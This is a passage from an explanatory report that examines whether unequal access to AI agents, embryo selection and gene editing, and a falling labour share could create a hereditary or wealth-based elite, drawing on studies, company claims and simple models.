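- The time it takes competitors and open-weight developers to match a new capability, counted from when the leader first has it internally. If this grew through several generations of models, it would be the best single sign of a lasting lead.
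- How quickly the price of a new capability falls. If a company could charge the original price for two or three years, nobody else would be offering a good substitute.
- Profit after the cost of developing the next model. High profits for several years would suggest that competitors couldn't undercut the leader.
- The share of the world's compute that one developer uses. A rise from OpenAI's 10–15% to more than half would leave too little for several equally strong rivals.
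- The speed of research at every leading company, measured in the same way. A persistent difference between companies would be much more worrying than a high speed at all of them.
- Where experienced frontier researchers have moved since 2022, and whether any company gains them year after year without losing many.

Anyone can follow the prices, and listed companies have to publish their profits. But only the companies know how good their unreleased models are and how fast their research is going, unless they give outsiders access. A company could therefore gain a decisive lead some time before the public rankings showed it.

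## Does better AI give the rich an edge over everyone else?

Anyone with enough money can rent the newest AI models, so rich people and large organizations might outperform everyone else through their tools alone, without being more talented. The size of this advantage depends on whether it comes from access to AI agents, their quality or their number, a distinction Sharp and colleagues draw.

### A small gap in quality and a huge one in quantity

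More than a billion people already use AI, and in December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (December 2026). The agents can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects.

Spending more doesn't buy a much better model. Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model for the general public, comes with all of the company's paid plans but not the free one, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). A billionaire who runs one copy gets the same model as a student with a subscription. The billionaire's copy may still be more useful. Sharp and colleagues think an agent's value depends heavily on the databases and software it can reach, and a hedge fund can connect its agents to market data that the student can't afford.

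The gap in quantity is much larger. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That would pay for ten years of the $20-a-month subscription. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

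The gap between the heaviest users and their colleagues is also growing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that daily use at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 in September, about seven times the median, to $23,000 in October, almost ten times the median.

These researchers' employer supplies the computing and doesn't pay list prices for it, so they aren't an example of rich people buying an advantage. But the figures show how much AI a skilled person can find a use for when somebody else pays. At $2,400 a day, a year of it would cost about $880,000, which many companies could afford but very few individuals could. The advantage of using more AI therefore goes mainly to organizations and the people who control them.

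But the benefits don't grow in proportion to the number of agents. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the benefits fell sharply when the agents were too alike, because they kept producing the same work. People also have to check what the agents do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools, ending with agents that work alone. Together, the tools increased saved code changes by 180%, but finished releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the big app stores, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

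Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which is very low. If both inputs have equal weights and start in equal amounts in the production formula from the economic argument, even unlimited AI work would raise output at a single stage of production by only 26% unless people also put in more effort. A rich company can hire more reviewers, and better AI may eventually do the reviewing. Until then, owning a thousand agents brings much less than a thousand times the benefit of owning one.

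### Models that require permission

In 2026, money wasn't always enough to get the strongest model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws that the company sent it to about 150 organizations in April instead of releasing it to the public, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic opened a model of the same class to everyone, with added safeguards. Since then it has sold each new version in two forms. Fable passes sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, while Mythos answers more of them itself and is sold only to organizations Anthropic has approved. Both cost the same per word, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

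A test of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much permission can matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic had it attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each, under the safeguards that apply to different customers. The safeguards for customers without approval blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model succeeded four times with approval for defensive work and 34 times with approval to carry out authorized test attacks.

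Businesses, universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can also apply, but they can't get approval for test attacks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the least restricted level, which covers systems like power grids and interbank transfers.

These restrictions are reasonable because the same skills would help criminals. Approved partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. But the restrictions also give established institutions strong tools that newcomers can't buy, and they let one company, in some cases with one government, decide who is trustworthy. This is a mild form of the exclusive access that Forethought fears could help someone seize power. For most ordinary work, the public waited about two months.

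### Who gains when everyone has the same AI

Most experiments give people the same AI tool and compare how much strong and weak performers gain. The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), examined 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced a chat assistant in stages. Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average when they had the assistant. The least experienced and least skilled gained most, by 34% in the study's first version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). The best workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Novices seem to have learned from the assistant what the best workers already did.

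The results were different for business owners. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Some were offered a business adviser on WhatsApp that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest were given an ordinary business guide. The adviser made no detectable difference on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly ended up nearly 10% worse off, while those who had been doing well may have gained about 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain.

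In its published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* concludes that weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose different parts of it to follow. The researchers had first thought the weaker owners asked about harder problems. The cost of AI would matter too, because the least profitable 5% of these businesses made about $15 a month or less, and a $20 subscription would have taken more than their entire profit.

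Both studies used chatbots much weaker than today's. A newer experiment also used a chat assistant but looked at a broader range of people. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to work out what had gone wrong in an imaginary business and write to the boss about it. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. When people who had used the assistant then answered follow-up questions without it, the gap was 0.200.

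Studies of agents are similarly mixed. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among developers who had been less active, which isn't quite the same as being less skilled. Suproteem Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, found that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted an agent's code 6% more often, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. That may be because they gave the agent better instructions.

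Two small studies suggest that AI agents can hide differences in skill without removing them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested 59 computer science students and found that agents hid differences in their background skill but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, which made it harder for them to extend. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) watched 20 professionals analyse data with an agent. Their expertise affected whether the result was valid and whether they could defend it more than whether it looked finished.

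AI has often helped weaker performers produce more, but they still struggle to tell good output from bad. This is only partly reassuring about a ruling class, because none of these studies compares rich people with poor people, or people with a thousand agents with people who have one. Talented people without money used to be able to sell their talent to the rich. If AI supplies most of that talent to everyone, the remaining differences may depend more on how much computing people can buy. The rich can also hire experts to check the AI's output.

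### Contests in which only relative quality counts

Smith argues in Noahpinion that some customers in adversarial fields, where one side's gain is the other's loss, will pay almost anything for the best model. His examples are cyber defence, trading and lawsuits, but political campaigns also fit. He adds that defenders have to pay even if no attacker can get the best model, because they still need it to find their own flaws first.

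Suppose two trading firms search for mispriced shares, and whichever finds one first takes the whole profit. The large firm runs 90 agents and the small firm runs 10. If all the agents use the same model and search independently, each firm's chance of being first equals its share of the total search speed.

| | Large firm's speed | Small firm's speed | Small firm finds it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
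| Both use the old model | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Both get a model ten times as fast | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Only the small firm gets it | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| Only the large firm gets it | 900 | 10 | 1% |

When both firms get the better model, they find each mispriced share in a tenth of the time, and the small firm still loses nine times out of ten. Falling AI prices wouldn't help the small firm either, because the large firm can also buy more agents at the lower price.

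But a big advantage doesn't automatically grow. In the first two rows, the small firm has 10% of the agents and wins 10% of the profits, so if both firms spend all their profits on more agents, their relative size stays about the same. If agents duplicate so much of each other's work that speed rises only with the square root of their number, the small firm wins 25% of the profits and gradually catches up. The large firm pulls away only if its share of the profits is larger than its share of the agents, for example because it also has a better model. Lasting dominance would therefore require exclusive access or some other advantage of scale, not just a larger starting budget.

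In cyber defence, the richer side can lose even with far more computing, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank searches nine times as fast as a gang of thieves, so it finds any given flaw first 90% of the time. If its software has 20 flaws and each search is independent, the gang still finds at least one of them first 88% of the time. The bank would have to search about 28 times as fast as the gang to have even a 50% chance of finding all 20 first. This supports Smith's point that banks will pay a lot for AI, but the AI companies are more obvious winners than the banks.

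Smith gives no data on how often the side with the better model wins. In a lawsuit, that side could search more documents and file more motions, but it couldn't change what a contract says. A campaign with a million AI agents would still have to compete for the attention of voters, who may already be tired of its messages.

### When agents bargain with each other

Some direct evidence comes from bargaining. In December 2025, for *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with no human help during the negotiations. The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, they randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

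Across all four runs, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Those are large differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run.

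This was a pilot study among colleagues with $100 each to spend. However, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models got better deals in simulated markets, both as buyers and as sellers. If people don't notice that a weaker agent is costing them money, they have no reason to switch or complain. Losing a few dollars on a bike doesn't create a ruling class, but the same small disadvantage in every rent, wage and insurance contract could add up over a lifetime.

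Skill at instructing agents may also matter. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. But in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), where people wrote their own agents' instructions, results were at least as unequal as when people negotiated directly, and they varied systematically with who wrote the instructions. The difference could be because Project Deal's participants only had to answer Claude's questions. If so, a well-designed interview might remove much of the advantage of people who write good instructions, but not the advantage of a better model.

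### Where a cheap agent is good enough

Medical advice is usually different, because patients aren't competing with each other. Suppose a cheap system advises 95 out of 100 patients correctly and the best system 97. Rich patients get slightly better advice, but this doesn't harm poor patients, who may previously have had no doctor to ask. If the two systems improve to 99 and 99.5, the gap shrinks from two percentage points to half a point. Sharp and colleagues expect a "good-enough tier" to serve most basic needs wherever extra capability adds little. Exceptions will remain, such as rare diseases that only the best system recognizes.

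Even in medicine, it can matter which side has the better AI agents. When a patient asks an insurer to pay for treatment, the patient's agent may have to negotiate with the insurer's agents. But without an agent, the patient might have faced the insurer alone. *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, makes this point about leases, contractors and insurance policies, which people often don't negotiate or compare because it takes too much effort. A weak agent could still leave them better off than they are today, even if the other side gains more.

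Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones or more of them. Such an agent could give a tenant competent advice about a lease, but it would help much less in a lawsuit against a landlord who runs a thousand agents, unless the court limited how much each side could file.

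## Could gene editing and embryo selection create a hereditary elite?

An advantage from better AI rarely lasts long, because others can usually rent the same tools within a year or so. Better genes could stay in a family for much longer.

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350, when about a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes that their families have accumulated over generations. They run business, science and the media, while the "Naturals" do low-paid work. The groups rarely marry each other and eventually become separate species. Silver didn't oppose the technology, and he thought it would spread because parents want to help their children and some can afford to. Harari's biological castes are much the same idea, except that the people who buy the enhancements are the owners of data.

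Debates about a genetic elite often mix up three technologies:

- Embryo selection ranks the embryos that a couple has already produced through IVF, in which a clinic fertilizes eggs outside the body. Several companies sell it.
- Single-gene editing corrects or disables one known gene. Scientists can do this in embryos in the laboratory, but the only confirmed births come from a Chinese experiment that ended with the scientist in prison.
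- Polygenic editing would change dozens or hundreds of genes in one embryo. Nobody can do this safely yet. It comes closest to what Silver had in mind.

### How a polygenic score works

Clinics have tested embryos and fetuses for single-gene diseases for decades. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which is caused by a specific mutation in the HBB gene. Intelligence, by contrast, depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

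To find these variants, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants in one person's DNA, counting each copy. Suppose one variant is associated with 0.1 extra IQ points per copy and another with 0.05 fewer. Someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gets a score of +0.15. Real scores can include millions of variants.

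Scientists measure a score's accuracy by how much of the variation between people it explains. The best scores explain up to 18% of the variation in cognitive and educational outcomes, according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* describes the scores as having poor portability, meaning they are less accurate for people who differ from those in the original research. Most of that research has used people of European ancestry, so the technology currently works best for people of that ancestry.

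### What a choice of ten embryos is worth

Geneticists can estimate the benefit of choosing the highest-scoring embryo with a short formula:

expected gain in IQ points = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is divided by two because the embryos have the same parents, so their scores have only about half the variance of unrelated people's scores. E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

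With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, picking the highest-scoring embryo gains about 5 points over picking one at random (1.54 × 15 × √0.05).

| Variation the score explains | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 | Gain from 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

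Twin studies attribute about 50% of the variation in general cognitive ability to genes, so the last row is close to the most that parents could gain by choosing among that many embryos, even with a perfect score. Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a hundred raises the gain by only 63%.

These figures are too optimistic if R² comes from a study of unrelated people. Children who inherit genes associated with high test scores also tend to grow up with educated parents, so a polygenic score reflects some of the effect of the home. That part of the score doesn't help anyone choose between embryos, because they would all grow up in the same home. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* tested this in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales. In early adulthood, the score's standardized effect on general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated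 people but only 0.15 within pairs of twins. The expected gain is proportional to this effect, so the gain in the example falls from 5 points to about 2.6.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a similar gain of about 2.5 IQ points using the scores of the time, with wide uncertainty for any individual child. The study also examined height, which is much easier to predict than intelligence, in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*.

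Parents usually can't get the full benefit either. The best embryo may not lead to a pregnancy, and with ten embryos, the second-best offers a gain of 3.4 points instead of 5.2. Some couples end up with only two or three usable embryos. Parents who also care about heart disease or schizophrenia have to compromise. If they give equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated trait, the expected gain in intelligence falls by about 30%.

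### The sellers' numbers

Nucleus Genomics, an American company whose investors include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, launched a new set of embryo scores in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the company's claim that the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten differ by an average of 14.3 IQ points. The company's white paper puts the benefit at 7 points, about half that, because parents who didn't pay for the test would get a random embryo, not the worst one. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* quotes another seller, Heliospect Genomics, as claiming more than six points.

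Nucleus's arithmetic is correct if its genetic score is as accurate as the company says. Nucleus says the score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings, so the figure already accounts for genetic scores predicting less well within families. But Nucleus also adjusted the figure upward to correct for the unreliability of the intelligence test it used, a short verbal and numerical test in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. People who take this test twice often get rather different results. If the test's reliability is around 0.6, the score would explain only about 11% of the variation in actual test results.

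The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because genes affect a child's ability but not lucky guesses in a test. But it assumes that a few minutes of puzzles measure the same ability as a thorough IQ test, only less precisely.

Critics also disagree with the sellers about how many IQ points embryo selection could ever add. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated a ceiling of 9 points from ten embryos, assuming that common genetic variants explain a third of the variation in intelligence. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling at 6, which by the formula above implies that these variants explain only about 14% of the variation. Nucleus says it has already reached 7, so either the company has overestimated its accuracy or The Infinitesimal's ceiling is too low. Independent researchers could settle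 this by testing the company's score on siblings who had taken a full IQ test.

The oldest children selected through polygenic screening are only about six, too young to provide the answer. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, says most of the evidence comes from modelling and very little from clinical results. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, concluded that clinics shouldn't use polygenic screening at all for now. In September the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

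Even the disputed gains are modest for one person. Seven extra IQ points would move an average child to about the 68th percentile. Siblings who grow up together already typically differ by about 12 points.

A small average gain has a much bigger effect at the top, though, which matters more for an elite. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a child with three times the chance of getting into MIT. A few IQ points can make a difference of about that size at the top. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. In a group whose average was five points higher, it would be about one in 260, nearly three times as many.

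But if 1% of all children had this advantage and came from otherwise average families, they would make up less than 3% of the people with IQs above 145, which is too few to monopolize talent.

### Correcting one gene

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

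He Jiankui's experiment ran into all the main safety problems of editing embryos. CRISPR can change DNA in the wrong place, called an off-target effect, and can also damage DNA at the intended site. It cuts both strands of the DNA, which in human embryos has sometimes caused the loss of an entire chromosome, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). His edits created new mutations with unknown effects instead of reproducing the natural one that protects some people from HIV.

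Another problem is mosaicism. An embryo starts dividing about a day after fertilization, and if the editor works in some cells but not others, the child will have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Clinics can't rule this out, because they can only remove a few cells from an embryo for testing. He Jiankui's own data showed signs of mosaicism. CCR5 also has other functions, and people without a working copy seem more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus.

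The tools have improved since then. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In July 2026, Hunt reported on two studies that had used it in human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at UCLA who wasn't involved in the studies, said she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier but now thought it might become possible for medical purposes.

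Embryo editing has also attracted investors. Cathy Tie's company Origin Genomics is testing gene editors on donated embryos in New York, and Preventive is doing similar work in San Francisco, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names two other companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out.

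Tie says she only wants to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doesn't believe the companies are honest about their motives and thinks their real business is improving babies. His suspicion is plausible. Undark describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about 100 scientists, investors and would-be parents discussed editing embryos to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier.

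Single-gene editing wouldn't make children much smarter, because no known gene has a large enough effect on normal intelligence. Its medical use is also limited, because parents can usually select a healthy embryo instead. If one parent carries one copy of a dominant disease mutation, for example, about half of the couple's embryos won't have it. Editing would mostly help couples who can't produce a healthy embryo or who keep losing the pregnancies. It could prevent a terrible disease in their families, but that wouldn't make them an elite.

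### Changing many genes at once

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues published the best analysis of polygenic editing, *Heritable polygenic editing*, in *Nature* in 2025. They calculated what would happen if someone changed up to ten variants linked to common diseases in an embryo, assuming that these variants cause the diseases.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Risk after ten edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
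| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

These effects are far larger than anything embryo selection can achieve. For some diseases, rare variants provide strong protection, and hardly anyone has two copies of them. A couple can't select an embryo with a protective variant that neither parent carries, but gene editing could add it. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation through selection. The formula for embryo selection gives a number that large if the genetic score used to rank the embryos explains about 12% of the variation in the trait, and a far smaller number if the score is more accurate.

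Visscher and colleagues didn't model intelligence, though they think such editing might one day change it on a large scale. Raising intelligence would probably take many more edits than lowering the risk of heart disease. They note that a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation. For IQ that is 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would require at least 100 successful edits. If each of 100 edits had a 1% chance of causing a harmful change elsewhere in the genome, the embryo would have a 63% chance of at least one such change.

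Scientists would also have to know which variants to edit. A variant often correlates with a disease only because it sits near the one that causes it. This makes little difference to a polygenic score, since the correlated variant still helps predict the disease, but editing it would do nothing useful and might do harm. In the *Nature* model, misidentifying the two most important variants for heart disease cuts the reduction in risk from 32-fold to less than tenfold.

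Many genetic variants have several effects, and evolution may have kept the harmful ones common because they are useful in another organ or at another age. Someone with 100 rare variants for high intelligence would have a combination that no living person has. Visscher and colleagues suggest that gene editors could use only combinations that occur naturally, which would be safer but would prevent anyone from creating people far beyond today's range.

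They expect that editing tens or hundreds of variants will become technically possible in about 30 years, but they call its practicality highly uncertain. Laboratories can already make dozens of edits at once in some cells, but doing so precisely in an embryo that will become a child is much harder.

### Would the advantages stay in the same families?

A caste requires more than a few gifted children. The advantage would have to last for generations and stay out of other people's reach.

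Embryo selection is currently expensive. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the price of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000 and describes the customers as mostly technology executives, investors and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. These include some of the same people who might own automated capital. But the price varies a lot. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that one Nucleus customer paid about $10,000.

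The genetic analysis should keep getting cheaper, as reading DNA has for decades. But IVF requires weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, and many couples who can conceive without it won't want to go through that. Even a rich woman who hires a surrogate must have the injections and the operation herself if she wants to use her own eggs.

Falling prices do less to spread the benefits of embryo selection than those of AI. Everyone can switch to a better AI model the day it becomes cheap, but cheap embryo selection does nothing for children who have already been born. A family that gets access 20 years late is therefore 20 years behind, even if it pays almost nothing.

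Governments could speed up access by paying for it, and would have a financial reason to if it prevented expensive diseases. Visscher and colleagues found that editing would at first make disease risk more unequal, and that inequality would fall below its starting level only once more than half of the population had edited genomes. Reaching that point would be difficult while most people conceive without IVF. Equal genes wouldn't guarantee equal power, either. In a 2019 short story by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, a programme raises poor children's intelligence, but employers and universities still favour the rich.

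Marriage would dilute an inherited advantage quickly. Suppose selection gives a child a genetic advantage of five IQ points, and that child later marries someone without one. Their children will inherit 2.5 points on average and their grandchildren 1.25. If the family selects embryos again in every generation but always marries outsiders, its advantage will level off at ten points. The gains would keep adding up only if its members always married people from similar families, reaching about 20 points after four generations, or roughly a century.

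Real marriages fall in between. The twin study cites a correlation of about 0.40 between spouses' cognitive abilities. If half of the variation in ability is genetic, that much sorting would raise the limit from ten points to 12 or 13. So Silver was right that a genetic upper class would need its own marriage market. Aristocracies have maintained such markets for centuries, but they used family names and land to decide who belonged. An ambitious parent today might prefer a brilliant or beautiful outsider.

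Exceptional parents also tend to have less exceptional children, because the parents benefited partly from luck and circumstances that genes don't transmit. If half of the variation is genetic and home life makes no difference, two parents with IQs of 130 will have children who average about 115. A five-point gain from selection would raise that to 120, so an elite that used today's technology would mostly be slowing its children's return towards the average.

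Polygenic editing could overcome all of this. An advantage of several standard deviations would still be large after one or two generations of marriage with outsiders, and parents could restore the missing variants in every generation. The case for a hereditary caste therefore depends almost entirely on polygenic editing, which doesn't exist yet.

### Bans, and ways around them

About 70 countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments, and Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to reverse this. In May 2025, two scientific societies and an industry group for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

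Embryo selection faces far fewer obstacles. Many countries allow clinics to test embryos only for serious diseases, but American companies can sell predictions of height and intelligence. A British or German couple with enough money can go to an American clinic, or in some cases have their embryos' DNA data analysed abroad.

R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer whom NPR interviewed, fears the same kind of tourism for gene editing, with unregulated clinics opening wherever the law is weakest. A ban could then backfire as a safeguard against a ruling class, because if editing worked, only people who could afford to travel would get the advantage that the ban's supporters feared. At present, editing is much more likely to fail and harm their children, which is a good reason to keep the bans. The case for them would be weaker once editing was safe.

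Governments may also compete. Visscher and colleagues think countries might allow editing embryos for intelligence for fear of falling behind others that already do. They cite an international survey in which 64% of respondents in India supported such editing, far more than in any other country surveyed. A government worried about falling behind could offer it to everyone, which would prevent a caste at home but could widen the gap with countries too poor to follow. The government could also reserve editing for officials and officers.

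### A 25-year generation in a race with AI

A child born from a selected embryo in 2026 will turn 25 in 2051. If polygenic editing arrives in 30 years, as the *Nature* paper suggests, the first people edited this way will turn 25 around 2080. Meanwhile, AI gets better and cheaper every year.

Inherited intelligence may be worth much less by the time children born from embryos selected today grow up. AI already solves mathematical problems that the most gifted people alive had failed to solve, and an extra seven IQ points will hardly help anyone compete with it. In the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, talent would barely affect a person's wealth.

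Inherited ability might keep more of its value if people go on supervising AI. Experts are still better than novices at spotting AI's mistakes, and when someone directs a thousand agents, a good or bad decision has a thousand times the effect, so a small difference in judgement could be worth a lot of money. But nobody has shown that polygenic scores for IQ predict this kind of judgement, and a supervisor can also get advice from another AI system.

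Alternatively, AI could make genetics advance much faster. Origin is already testing gene editors that scientists designed with AI. Better models could also identify which variants cause a trait, removing one of the main obstacles to polygenic editing, so 30 years may be too long an estimate.

The biggest acceleration could come from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. If it succeeds, couples could choose among hundreds of embryos without the injections and operation needed to collect eggs. With 1,000 embryos and a score as accurate as Nucleus claims, the formula gives a gain of about 15 points.

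Scientists could go further by growing eggs and sperm from the best embryos in the laboratory, combining them, and repeating the process. Several generations of selection might then take a few years instead of a century. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, judged that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that stem-cell-derived eggs and sperm could make very large changes possible. That judgment still looks right, as researchers have bred mice from lab-grown eggs but the work in humans remains at an early stage.

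However good these tools become, the children they produce will still need about two decades to grow up, and careful scientists would want to watch the first ones do so before treating many more. Enhanced children could become the main source of anyone's power only if AI stalled for a long time or governments held it back. More plausibly, people who already rule through wealth and machines would later buy genetic advantages for their families, which might help them justify their position.

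Treating adults would avoid the wait for a new generation to grow up. Doctors already edit the blood cells of people with sickle cell disease, and similar treatments could become routine for risks such as high cholesterol. Death has ended many dictatorships, so a ruler who lived decades longer would be a more direct threat than one whose grandchildren were more intelligent. Intelligence would be much harder to increase in adults, because it depends on thousands of genetic variants and on brain cells that gene-editing tools can't easily reach.

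## Is income already shifting from workers to owners?

American workers now get a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. Trammell and Patel would expect such a shift under full automation, but most of the decline happened before modern AI, and inflation explains much of the latest drop.

The US labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It has averaged about 55.6% in the 2020s, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*. The drop from 63.9% to that average is about three-quarters of the total fall, so even if AI had caused all the rest, it would explain only about a quarter.

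In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported a lower figure, 52.8%, for the second quarter. It later revised its data, which is why 53.0% is the new record low. A change of a few tenths of a point therefore means very little.

### Why official figures differ

The Commerce Department's figure is lower still. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. The year 2026 will probably be the first since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

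Part of the difference comes from how the two agencies treat self-employed people. The Commerce Department counts only what employers pay, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate for self-employed people's work, assuming they earn the same per hour as employees. Suppose employees earn 50 of every 100 dollars, self-employed people take home 10, and companies keep 40. The Commerce Department's method gives a labour share of 50%. If the self-employed work a tenth as many hours as employees, the bureau credits them with 5 dollars and gets 55%. Counting all 10 dollars as pay would give 60%.

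Tax rules make this worse. Many partners in law firms and hedge funds take their pay as a share of the profits, and the Commerce Department counts that pay as profit. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute thinks this explains some of the decline in workers' share of income, but that the main reason is their lack of bargaining power.

Housing also affects the measured labour share. National accounts count the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes as income, although nobody works for it. The Commerce Department's total includes this income, which lowers the labour share, while the bureau leaves it out.

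Neither measure subtracts depreciation, which is a problem when companies buy many chips that lose value quickly. Suppose workers' share falls from 55% to 53% of income while the cost of replacing worn-out equipment rises from 15% to 18%. Workers still get about 65% of the income left after replacing the equipment, so owners haven't gained at their expense.

### How much of the fall could AI explain?

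Workers' share of income began to fall in the 1970s, and the decline sped up in the 2000s. Economists blame cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital, and the growth of very productive companies that employ few people, all of which started long before ChatGPT.

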